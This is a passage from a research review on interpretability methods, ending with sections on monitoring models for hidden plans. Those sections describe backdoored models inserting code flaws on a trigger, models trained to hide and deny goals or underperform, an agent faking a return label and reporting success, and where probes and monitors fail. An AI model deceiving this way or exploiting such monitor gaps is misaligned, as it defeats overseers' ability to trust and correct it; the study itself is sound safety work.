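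*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adds that compensation can mislead researchers about what a component does, as well as how important it is. Researchers may ablate a component by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value from another text. The paper treats these as different doses of one intervention, and the dose depends on the prompt. Two methods of ablation could therefore give different results for the same component.

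Speculative features are especially prone to this problem because the model may be able to compute them again later. Suppose researchers delete the Spain feature at "Valencia" and the model still answers "Spain". The model may normally read the stored fact, but look it up again from the city's name when the fact is missing. To test this, researchers would have to block both routes, as Maar and colleagues did with the two sources of the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B.

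### Pathways that are normally idle

Steering and patching have the opposite problem, since they can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch along one direction instead of replacing the whole hidden state. If h is the original state, h′ is the state from another run and v is a direction of length 1, the patched state is

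h + (v · h′ − v · h) v.

A direction in the hidden state can differ between the two runs even though no later part of the model uses it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected. A dormant direction can affect the output but has the same value in both runs. Patching along either direction alone doesn't change the output, but patching along a mixture of the two does, because the difference in the disconnected direction then changes the value of the dormant one.

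Their toy network copies its input, x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. The first entry is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and researchers patch from a run with input 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two entries.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
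|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output changes to 5, as if the patch had replaced the signal, but h₃ is still 1. The whole effect comes from h₂, which is zero in every normal run.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. DAS found a direction inside a feed-forward block that seems to contribute little to the task. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% once its disconnected part was removed. Replacing the block's entire activation increased the preference by 8%. Feed-forward blocks have many disconnected directions. This one converts 3,072 numbers into 768,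 so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. DAS could find an effective direction even after the researchers replaced the block's weights with random numbers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these effects reflect how networks spread information over many dimensions. They also point out that patching along the GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half is large for one component, because several such shifts together could change the answer.

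The reply also argues that the test for illusions can reject a correct direction. In the toy network, h₃ is clearly correct. Removing the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8. But the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and the remainder is shorter. After it is rescaled, the patch raises the output to 5. Patching along the rescaled remainder of the illusory mixture also raises the output to 5, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. This is because the output depends on only one direction, which is all that can remain in either case. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the block's output has 768 dimensions.

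The disagreement over the word "illusion" is harder to settle because it depends on which coordinates are natural. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden state would make the mixture look like the correct direction. Their strongest evidence is probably the random-weights result, because a block with random weights has learned nothing about the task.

### Guarding against false effects

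One safeguard is to replace the whole hidden state as well, since this transfers only what the model computed. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. DAS normally selects for larger effects, so it tends to find such parts. The paper examines 4,630 places in small language models where replacing the whole state had no detectable effect. At 4,300 of them, patching a direction trained with DAS still changed the output significantly, though most of these effects were small.

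They recommend reporting the effect of a trained direction together with the effect of the whole state. If the whole state has no effect, the direction's effect is not evidence that the model uses that place. This check would catch the feed-forward direction in GPT-2, but not the mixture in the toy network, whose effect exactly equals that of the whole state. A direction with a larger effect than the whole state isn't necessarily wrong, either. Makelov and colleagues found one in GPT-2's residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), and several other tests supported it.

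For a speculative feature, researchers must make this comparison in a continuation that needs the feature. Otherwise the Spain feature, for example, would appear as idle as a truly dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues define dormancy relative to a set of inputs, so a direction that is dormant in one set of texts may be active in another. Good evidence for a real pathway would be an ordinary text in which the direction is active and removing it changes the output.

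Interventions can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. They added the average difference between the two classes to the hidden states of class B. The network then output A, but in one case only because the change activated a unit that none of the original inputs activated. In an extended version, the same change produced A in some contexts and a third class, C, in others where the network would not normally output C. Steering a speculative feature could also look harmless in one continuation and have an unintended effect in another.

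Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting how far each intervention moves hidden states from their natural range. Some published experiments multiply a feature's strength by as much as 15, which could move the states far outside that range. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream, because information from earlier layers can bypass a feed-forward block but not the residual stream at the same position. Wu, Geiger and colleagues add that researchers should train a direction on many examples and test it on new ones.

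### Downstream connections

Testing every feature in every continuation would take a lot of compute, so it would help to know in advance where a feature is likely to matter. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the color green and promote words for it. Both were active when a model answered "What is the color of grass?" Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

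The two features had different effects because they feed into different features. The feature that changed the answer connects to features for naming colors, including one that promotes the word "green". The other was present but unused in the question about grass. It connects to features for writing colors as hexadecimal codes, as in web design, which suggested a continuation that would use it. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

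To test this more widely, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when they inhibited it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. The table gives the average rank of the correct feature, where 0 means it was always ranked first and random ordering would give 0.5.

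| Information about each feature | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream connections improved the predictions, which remained poor. Anthropic presents the results as preliminary, and ten groups are too few to estimate the benefit precisely. The connections are most useful for choosing which continuations to test, because a connection alone doesn't show how much the model relies on it.

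### Selective features and causal features

Researchers often choose features that respond strongly to one thing and hardly at all to others. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested whether such features are also the ones that affect the output most. The method has five stages: stating in advance what to look for, extracting features, intervening on them, testing them on altered prompts, and evaluating them as monitors for a deployed system.

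Munigety applied it to GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John. Some sparse autoencoder features were highly active when a particular name was the correct answer and much less active when that name was the wrong one. Removing one of these features reduced the model's log-odds preference for the correct name by an average of 0.67, from about 3.7. The reduction occurred only in prompts where the feature's name was the answer.

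The model was still right on 98% of prompts after 15 such features were removed together. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant ways to solve the task. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because at least ten of the features stand for different names, so most of them are irrelevant to any single prompt.

High selectivity doesn't guarantee a large effect. Among the ten most selective features, the one for "Sid" was over 300 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when it was the wrong one, yet removing it reduced the preference by only 0.34. For "Jane", the ratio was 19 and the reduction was 1.16. Across the ten, the more selective features tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56), but with so few features, a correlation of this size could be chance. The selectivity ratio can also become very large just because a feature is almost inactive in the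 comparison prompts.

The difference between presence and use became clearer when Munigety reworded the prompts to the form "it was John who handed a drink to". The features were still active at 80% to 90% of their original strength, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and for the "Sid" feature it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The features could still distinguish prompts in which their name was the answer from prompts without that name, so they remained useful for detecting what the model represents, but they were much less reliable for changing what it writes.

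## How should interpretability tools represent features computed for later use?

When Munigety reworded the prompts about who gave a drink to whom, the features for names stayed active but had much less effect on the output. A tool that lists active features would have shown little change, while one that lists only influential features would have dropped some of the name features. Whether a speculative feature appears in an explanation can therefore depend on which of these two criteria the tool uses.

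### Sparse autoencoders

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. If each feature's direction has length 1 and the features have strengths f₁ to f_m, the loss for one hidden state *r* is

‖r − r̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m),

where r̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets the penalty for using many features. Neither term depends on what the model does with the hidden state. The autoencoder will therefore tend to represent the Spain feature at "Valencia" whether or not a question about the country follows, as long as the feature accounts for enough of the hidden state in enough texts. A direction that no later computation ever reads can earn a place in the dictionary in the same way.

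Ordinary sparse autoencoders can help find speculative features, but they can't distinguish these from features with no use. They can also miss weak or rare features, even ones that a later answer depends on. Reconstructions of Claude 3 Sonnet's hidden states left up to 35% of the variation unexplained, and rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries.

An end-to-end sparse autoencoder, a method that Dan Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from the model's output instead. During training, the reconstruction replaces the real hidden state, and the loss measures how much the model's predictions change:

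D(1) + D(2) + … + D(n) + λ · (the sum of all feature strengths),

where D(j) is the divergence between the predictions at position j with and without the replacement. If the loss for a feature at one position covered only the prediction at that same position, the autoencoder would have no reason to keep the Spain feature. If it also covers later positions, and these read the reconstructed states through attention, then every training text that asks for the country rewards keeping the feature. Averaged over many texts, this reward is roughly the feature's expected use, with the training texts determining how likely each continuation is.

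But the penalty applies whenever the feature is active, while the feature helps only when the text makes it useful. In the invented numbers for the Valencia story, the expected use was 0.27 for the feature "this token names a city" and 0.20 for the Spain feature. A penalty of 0.25 per activation would keep the city feature and drop the Spain feature, even though the Spain feature's benefit is 2.00 whenever a question about the country comes. Uses that would come after a training text ends don't count at all.

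Features chosen for their effect on the output may also be harder to name. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) showed a language model several texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The model did worse on features from transcoders trained end to end than on those from the researchers' own method, which did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way. The test used only one small model.

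### How an attribution graph is built

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to construct the kind of graph that traced "rabbit" back to the line break. The method starts by replacing the model's feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. The resulting model only roughly copies the original. For an 18-layer model, the copy's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts in a test set that excluded the easiest ones.

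To explain one prompt, the researchers make the copy exact for that prompt. They add the remaining errors as extra nodes, and fix the attention patterns and the scaling of hidden states at their values from the original run. Each connection between features is then linear. If feature s has strength a(s), its contribution to feature t is

A(s, t) = a(s) · w(s, t),

where w(s, t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t, including those through attention. The total input to a feature is the sum of these contributions.

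A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers choose an output token and prune everything that has little influence on it. They ignore the signs of the contributions and scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If M is the matrix of these scaled contributions, then

B = M + M² + M³ + …

gives the total strength of all paths between any two nodes. Suppose the chosen output is "Spain", and it gets 0.6 of its input from the Spain feature at "Valencia" and 0.4 from features of the question. If the Spain feature gets all its input from the token "Valencia", that token's influence on the output is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The feature "Valencia is on the coast" has no path to the output, so its influence is zero and it disappears.

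The Spain feature disappears in the same way if the researchers trace the comma after "Valencia" or the veterinarian's name. Pruning less keeps more nodes (for one prompt, 236 instead of the default 55), but it won't bring the Spain feature back, because a feature with no path to the chosen output has zero influence at any setting. A feature that went unused can stay in the graph if it also contributes to the chosen output, as "habit" apparently did in the graph for "rabbit".

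Fixing the attention patterns hides other features, including some that the model used. An earlier position can help a later one by supplying information for it to read, or a key that causes the later position to attend to it. The graph includes the information but doesn't show why attention selected it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output but leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which presumably made the model attend to the earlier "Sally".

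The feature recording that "Aunt" came before "Sally" is used mainly at later positions, and it is missing from the graph even though the researchers traced the right output. The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II. Interventions showed that three features active on the correct option were crucial to the answer, but the graph didn't show their role.

### Tracing later outputs and attention

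The simplest way to recover a speculative feature is to extend the text to a point where the feature might affect the output, then trace the output there. Researchers can do this for several continuations of the same text. The hidden state at "Valencia" is the same in all of them, so if a feature there influences the answer to one question but not another, the difference must come from how later positions use it.

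Ameisen and colleagues use a similar comparison to find relevant features that are inactive in a given prompt. For example, they compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find features that lead the model to decline to answer. For speculative features, researchers would keep the beginning of the text and change what follows.

A single graph could also have several targets. The existing method can trace several candidates for the next token and weight each by its probability. Researchers could extend this to later positions by weighting each target by the probability of its continuation. But the graph would soon become unreadable, since a pruned graph for one token often has tens of thousands of connections. It may be more practical to calculate each feature's influence on many later outputs and draw the graph for only one of them.

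Explaining attention is harder. An attention score is the inner product of a query and a key, so every feature at the reading position can interact with every feature at the position it reads. About a hundred active features at each position gives 10,000 pairs for one attention head and one pair of positions. The computation may also be spread over several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained transcoders that can move features between positions. When they limited each feature to a single head, they needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy.

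These transcoders show what information moves and where it goes, but they take the attention patterns from the original model. To explain the patterns themselves, Jermyn and colleagues tried pairing each query feature with just one key feature. About a thousand pairs accounted for nearly all of the effect, and these mostly involved copying from context. The method did not reproduce the attention patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features. Jermyn and colleagues said their biggest remaining problem was explaining why models attend where they do.

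### Which weights did the model need?

Parameter decomposition divides up a model's weights instead of its hidden states. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, approximating each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads the strength of one direction in its input and writes a proportional amount of another direction to its output. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents across the model, of which an average of 205 were needed at any one position.

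To determine which subcomponents are needed, a second network gives each one a causal importance between 0 and 1 at each position. Training pushes these values down while requiring the model's predictions to stay nearly the same when unimportant subcomponents are partly or wholly removed, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to change the predictions as much as possible. The comparison covers every position in the text, so a subcomponent counts as needed at one position if removing it there changes the output at a later one.

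In the Valencia story, the weights that look up the country would count as needed if the question is about the country, but not if it is about the veterinarian's name. The second network can make this distinction because, unlike the language model, it processes the text in both directions. Bushnaq and colleagues report a real case that looks similar. One subcomponent helps compute the keys for words such as "there", "here" and "it". It tends to be important when a verb such as "is" or "seems" follows, because the verb's position then attends back to the word.

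Subcomponent activation is a separate measure of how strongly the hidden state at a position matches the direction that the subcomponent reads. It can be high even when causal importance is zero. A subcomponent that looks for "there" or "it" from the verb's position is strongly active on most verbs of this kind, but it is usually unimportant after "she" or "they". Together, the two measures would show that a speculative feature is present in many texts but needed in only some.

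The method also handles some backup components, such as those that let a model look up the country again if the fact stored at "Valencia" is missing. Any combination of unimportant subcomponents should be removable, including both routes together, so at least one route must count as important. The choice between them could be arbitrary, though, because training favors smaller sets of important subcomponents.

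In practice, the importance values are only approximate. Keeping just the subcomponents with nonzero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the original model's loss after 12% of its training. A more intensive search for damaging combinations also found some that changed the predictions drastically. Because the importance values depend on later text, researchers can't calculate them in the same way while a model is still generating its output.

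Here too, tracing one output hides work done for other tokens. For "The princess lost her crown", Bushnaq and colleagues recalculated the importance values for only the prediction of "her". One version of the graph had six subcomponents and gave "her" a higher probability than the full model did. But the researchers found combinations of the omitted subcomponents that lowered this probability to below 0.0005. A version designed to withstand such combinations needed 150 subcomponents. A small graph can therefore reproduce an output while leaving out much of the computation behind it.

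### What should an explanation include?

One answer is that an explanation should include everything a hidden state encodes. Researchers then don't need to guess what will matter later, since a feature that seems unused now may help answer a later question.

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, argue that such a list would mix features of the model with features of the data. In one of their examples, a network receives two numbers, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve. The network never uses this relationship, but an autoencoder could still find the curve in the hidden states because the inputs lie on it.

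Another example is a layer of ten neurons that approximates x². The next layer uses only the one combination of their outputs that gives x². The other nine independent directions are by-products of the calculation, but the hidden states alone don't show that they are unimportant. If a large model runs thousands of such calculations in overlapping groups of neurons, an autoencoder could find many plausible features that the model never uses.

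Commenters on the post replied that researchers can test a feature by changing it and seeing whether the output changes. The authors agreed that this gives some evidence about individual features, but they want a method that finds the right features to begin with. Another commenter argued that it is valuable to know which human concepts a model represents, even if the model divides them up differently, as when an autoencoder finds "red square" but the model uses "red" and "square" separately. The authors acknowledged that their argument was not conclusive, which is why the title says "may be".

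Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument doesn't count against speculative features. By their standard, the Spain feature belongs to the model because some part of the model can read it. It looks as idle as the nine unused directions in a story that ends with a request for the veterinarian's name, but nothing in the model reads those directions in any text.

A stricter answer is to include only features that affect some output in the text at hand. This keeps explanations short and ties every part to something the model did. It is a reasonable standard for explaining why a model wrote a particular word, but it doesn't show what the model would have done with a different question.

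Explanations of single texts may still add up to a fuller account. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a useless decomposition could explain every text perfectly with a separate component for each, like a lookup table. Requiring that unimportant components can be removed in any combination rules this out, because a component made for one text would interfere with others. In principle, researchers could then combine the components needed for several texts into one explanation. Combining those for the stories where the model must give the name, the city or the country would include the Spain feature. The current decomposition may not be robust enough for this.

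The remaining option is to include what the model would use across likely continuations. This fits speculative features best, since training produces them for their average benefit over many texts. But somebody has to decide which continuations are likely, and an average can hide a rare but serious use. A feature with an effect of 2.00 in one continuation out of a thousand has an expected use of only 0.002. Reporting the effect's size and probability separately would avoid this problem.

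Tools for measuring average use are also still limited. To calculate how strongly one feature feeds another across many texts, Ameisen and colleagues weight the connection between them by how often both are active together, which removes connections between features that are never active together. But the calculation covers only connections within a position, so it leaves out whatever later positions read through attention.

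For most purposes, expected use seems the best basis for describing what a model has prepared, though use in the text is enough to explain a single output. A full list of encoded features is still a good place to start, as long as nobody takes a feature's presence on the list as evidence that the model uses it. Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about features related to lying, since a model can represent lies without telling them.

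### Would myopic models be easier to read?

Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models could be easier to interpret. If training never rewards a hidden state for helping later positions, researchers can look for how most features help predict the next token. They would have less need to trace each feature through every continuation where it might matter.

Myopic training would not remove every feature that is useless for predicting the next token, because circuit sharing would still produce some. Later positions would also continue to attend to earlier ones, so researchers would still need to explain attention.

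The myopic version of GPT-2 small had a loss 0.12 higher than the normal one, and the gap seemed to grow with model size. Myopic models also failed at some tasks that require preparation. And a myopic model would have to be used in place of the normal one, since explaining how it works wouldn't explain a normal model that has learned to pre-cache.

Separating the two kinds of work, as Monea and colleagues did, may be a better compromise. It lowered the loss, though it took extra computation, and researchers would know where to look for features meant for later positions. Nobody seems to have tested whether either kind of model is easier to interpret.

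### What a feature label should record

Automated scores check how well a feature's label matches the texts that activate it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores fail to separate trained models from random ones. A random transformer has not learned to use any of its features, so a high score can't be evidence that a model uses the feature.

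Labels often also include the words that a feature directly promotes. These words can be misleading for a speculative feature, because they describe only its effect on the next token. The Spain feature might slightly promote the word "Spain" at "Valencia", although the model is about to write a comma and may never mention the country.

A better label would also record which later positions read the feature and how often it matters. The table gives this information for three subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues found in the second layer of their model. All three help compute keys, so they can affect the output only by attracting attention to their own positions.

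| Subcomponent | What activates it | Where it is read | How often it is important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key 329 | Almost any token | Mostly at the next few positions | 99.8% of tokens |
| Key 119 | Punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words | Mostly at positions further on | 16% of tokens |
| Key 485 | "There", and also "here" and "it" | At later verbs such as "is" and "seems" | Mainly when such a verb follows; no rate given |

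For speculative features, the most useful rate is how often the model uses the feature when it is active. Suppose one feature is active on 1% of tokens and used in a tenth of those cases, while another is active on 0.1% of tokens and always used. Both are used on 0.1% of tokens, but when the first is active, there is a 90% chance that the model won't use it. The label should also say which texts the rate was measured on, because a feature that is rarely used in stories may be used constantly in a geography lesson.

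## What does this mean for finding plans a model does not state?

A rarely used feature could still matter a great deal if it were part of a harmful plan. Hanna and Ameisen argue that planning inside models is worth studying partly because a model that can plan without writing the plan down could pursue a secret goal while its text looks harmless. Some monitors therefore check a model's hidden states as well as its output.

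Such a monitor can report a plan that doesn't exist, because hidden states also represent topics, rejected options and other people's intentions. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "habit" and then wrote "rabbit", and a model summarizing an email about a planned fraud has to represent the fraud. The monitor can also miss a real plan. If it traces only the current output, as an attribution graph does, it leaves out a goal that the model has prepared but won't act on until much later.

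### False alarms when plans are rare

With invented numbers, suppose that 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain a real plan. A detector catches 9 of them and also fires on 1% of the other 9,990, which gives about 100 false alarms. The share of its alarms that are right is

9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%.

Researchers usually summarize a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Even with a high AUROC, most of a detector's alarms can be false if positive cases are rare. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report a probe with an AUROC of 0.997 that caught 94% of one model's lies about a hidden goal and fired on 2% of its honest answers. If only 10 transcripts in 10,000 contained such a lie, fewer than 5% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

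Checking the same transcript repeatedly produces more false alarms. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested software agents on everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, in runs that averaged 16 turns. If a monitor checked every turn with a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent, it would fire at least once in about 15% of harmless runs. In the invented example, that would mean almost 1,500 false alarms for 9 correct ones. Errors within a run are probably not independent, so the real number would be lower.

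A monitor can be worth running even if most of its alarms are false. Munigety assumed that a missed error in a customer-service system costs $50 and a false alarm $0.42. At those costs, 9 correct alarms would save $450 and 100 false ones would cost $42. If someone had to read a long transcript to check each alarm, at a cost of $5, the false alarms would cost $500, more than the correct ones saved. But a hidden plan could do far more than $50 of harm, so the right threshold for raising an alarm depends on where the monitor is used.

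### Signals before the act

In 2024, Anthropic introduced "defection probes" for models trained to misbehave. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. To build a probe, the researchers recorded the model's hidden state after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and with the answer "yes", then subtracted the "yes" state from the "no" state. The difference is a direction, and they measured how far the hidden states of new prompts lay along it.

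The probe had an AUROC of 0.993 using only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It detected more than the year, because it hardly separated 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to code, where the model behaved normally in both years.

Other results suggest that this was an easy case. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger, scored as high as 0.987. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. The two kinds of prompt evidently differed so much inside the model that many directions separated them. Anthropic warned that this difference might be a side effect of how the researchers trained the behavior into the model, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might look different.

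It is also unclear whether the probe detected a plan. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes conditioned deception, such as an opossum playing dead, from deception that depends on what someone else believes, such as a bluff in poker. A model that inserts flaws whenever it sees "2024" may be following a learned reflex. The probe would then be detecting that the reflex is about to occur, which is useful, but we would learn little from it about how to detect a strategy.

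### Intention, instructions or topic?

Apollo Research's 2025 deception probes were meant to detect the intention to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Apollo's researchers told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supplied the same factual statement as its answer in both cases. They trained a linear probe to tell the two instructions apart, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

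The probes scored above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading, but they also flagged some honest answers as deceptive. Later work found that they often flagged fiction and role-play. When Natarajan and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 9B, it scored only 0.374 on a set of questions where the model had an incentive to lie about facts it knew. In one example, with a prompt to protect Boeing's reputation, the probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag answers that depart from what the role calls for.

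Researchers trained 2,000 deception probes and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. They conclude that these probes detect intent rather than content. But the two training classes differ only in their instructions, so a probe could learn to detect the instruction to deceive instead of the intent.

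Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested such alternatives on eight probe designs from earlier work and one of their own. They had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and compared their false answers with true answers from the ordinary assistant. In a second version, both answers followed the character's prompt, so the prompt no longer showed which answer was true. A third test made truth conflict with obedience. The model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were the correct "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the incorrect "[11]", which follows it.

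The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Basis of the probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" (Anthropic) | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie (Apollo) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
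| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The earlier probes seem to rely heavily on whether an answer follows instructions. The new probe avoids this because its training data included prompts that told the model to give false answers. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the data to remove that confusion, so the probe's perfect score on the third test is unsurprising. They expect that other confusions remain.

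A probe could score perfectly here and still be bad at finding plans. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, so a successful probe should flag a model that plays a flat-earther at the user's request. That makes sense for catching false statements, but it would be a false alarm for someone looking for hidden plans.

A single direction may not be enough to find an unstated plan. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize arguments for wrong answers. The probes' accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for models above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions trained to reason. The researchers repeatedly removed the direction they had found and searched again, and identified between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encoded deception, depending on the model.

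### Detecting acts and detecting goals

Hollinsworth and colleagues have the most favorable results so far. They trained larger probes, which combine many layers and tokens, on 163,016 transcripts labeled for whether the model says something it believes to be false. They then tested the probes on agents with a hidden side task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared each probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes".

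The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught at least 25 percentage points more of the relevant steps than a text monitor. The researchers set this threshold on the test data, so false alarms could be more common on other data. They acknowledge that this may be a problem in practice.

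This test measures detection of acts, not of plans. The agents had their side task from the start, but a step counted as positive only once the agent had begun to act on that task, so an earlier alarm would count as false. In the example shown, the score crosses the threshold at the first step of the side task.

A deceptive act isn't always planned in advance. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent created its own label, sent it, and reported success. A monitor should catch this deception, but the agent may have thought of it only when the forwarding failed.

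Hollinsworth and colleagues came closer to detecting goals in tests on eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. When asked about a specific goal, each model gave the same kind of denial whether or not it had that goal, so the text alone couldn't reveal a lie. The probes separated true from false denials with an AUROC above 0.90 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. Comparing the probabilities each model gave to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well on average. Both methods require someone to suspect the right goal and ask about it.

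One of these models steered customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only if the system prompt identified them as enterprise users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials with enterprise users but only 2% with free-tier users. The goal was still in the model's weights, but the free-tier prompt apparently didn't activate it, so the hidden states contained little for a probe to find. Reading hidden states can't reveal a goal that the current text doesn't activate.

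We don't know how much such models can teach us about real hidden goals. *Did you lie?* (2026) questions whether models trained for these tests hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If a model doesn't represent its supposed goal, a probe that finds nothing is correct. Hollinsworth and colleagues think this explains the score of 0.63 for the model trained to underperform at mathematics. When they put an example of the hidden behavior in the prompt, the score rose to 0.93.

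### Decisions made before the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can look for plans there. This works less well if the model has already decided before it starts writing. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear probe could predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the new decision instead of resisting it.

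*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports similar results for final answers. Steering changed the answer, and the reasoning before it sometimes contained invented facts that supported the new answer. In other cases, the new answer did not follow from the reasoning. These other cases are better evidence that the answer came first, because where the reasoning does support the new answer, steering might have changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer. The paper concludes that the probes probably find concepts that are enough to determine the answer, not a separate feature for the answer.

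These findings meet part of the standard for planning, since changing an early state altered both the later choice and the text leading up to it. They probably apply mainly to decisions a model can make in a single pass, since Xu and colleagues found almost no early sign of the answer to a many-step counting problem. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to long, difficult plans than to quick decisions, though models that can use filler tokens can do some extra computation without writing anything informative.

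### Describing hidden states in words

A probe can find only what researchers have trained it to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a more open-ended method. One language model, V, turns a hidden state h into a short text, and another, R, tries to rebuild the hidden state from that text. Training reduces the error

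‖h − R(V(h))‖².

Like the loss of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, this error doesn't depend on whether the original model uses the information. The descriptions can therefore include options and topics that the model doesn't use. They can also be false, because training rewards only the reconstruction. In the models tested, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

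When Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet about the carrot, the description of its hidden state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, rebuilt the hidden state from both versions, and steered the model along the difference between the two. Steering changed the ending about half the time, to "mouse" and "house" about equally often. So the method found an unstated plan, though it was a harmless one that the researchers already expected.

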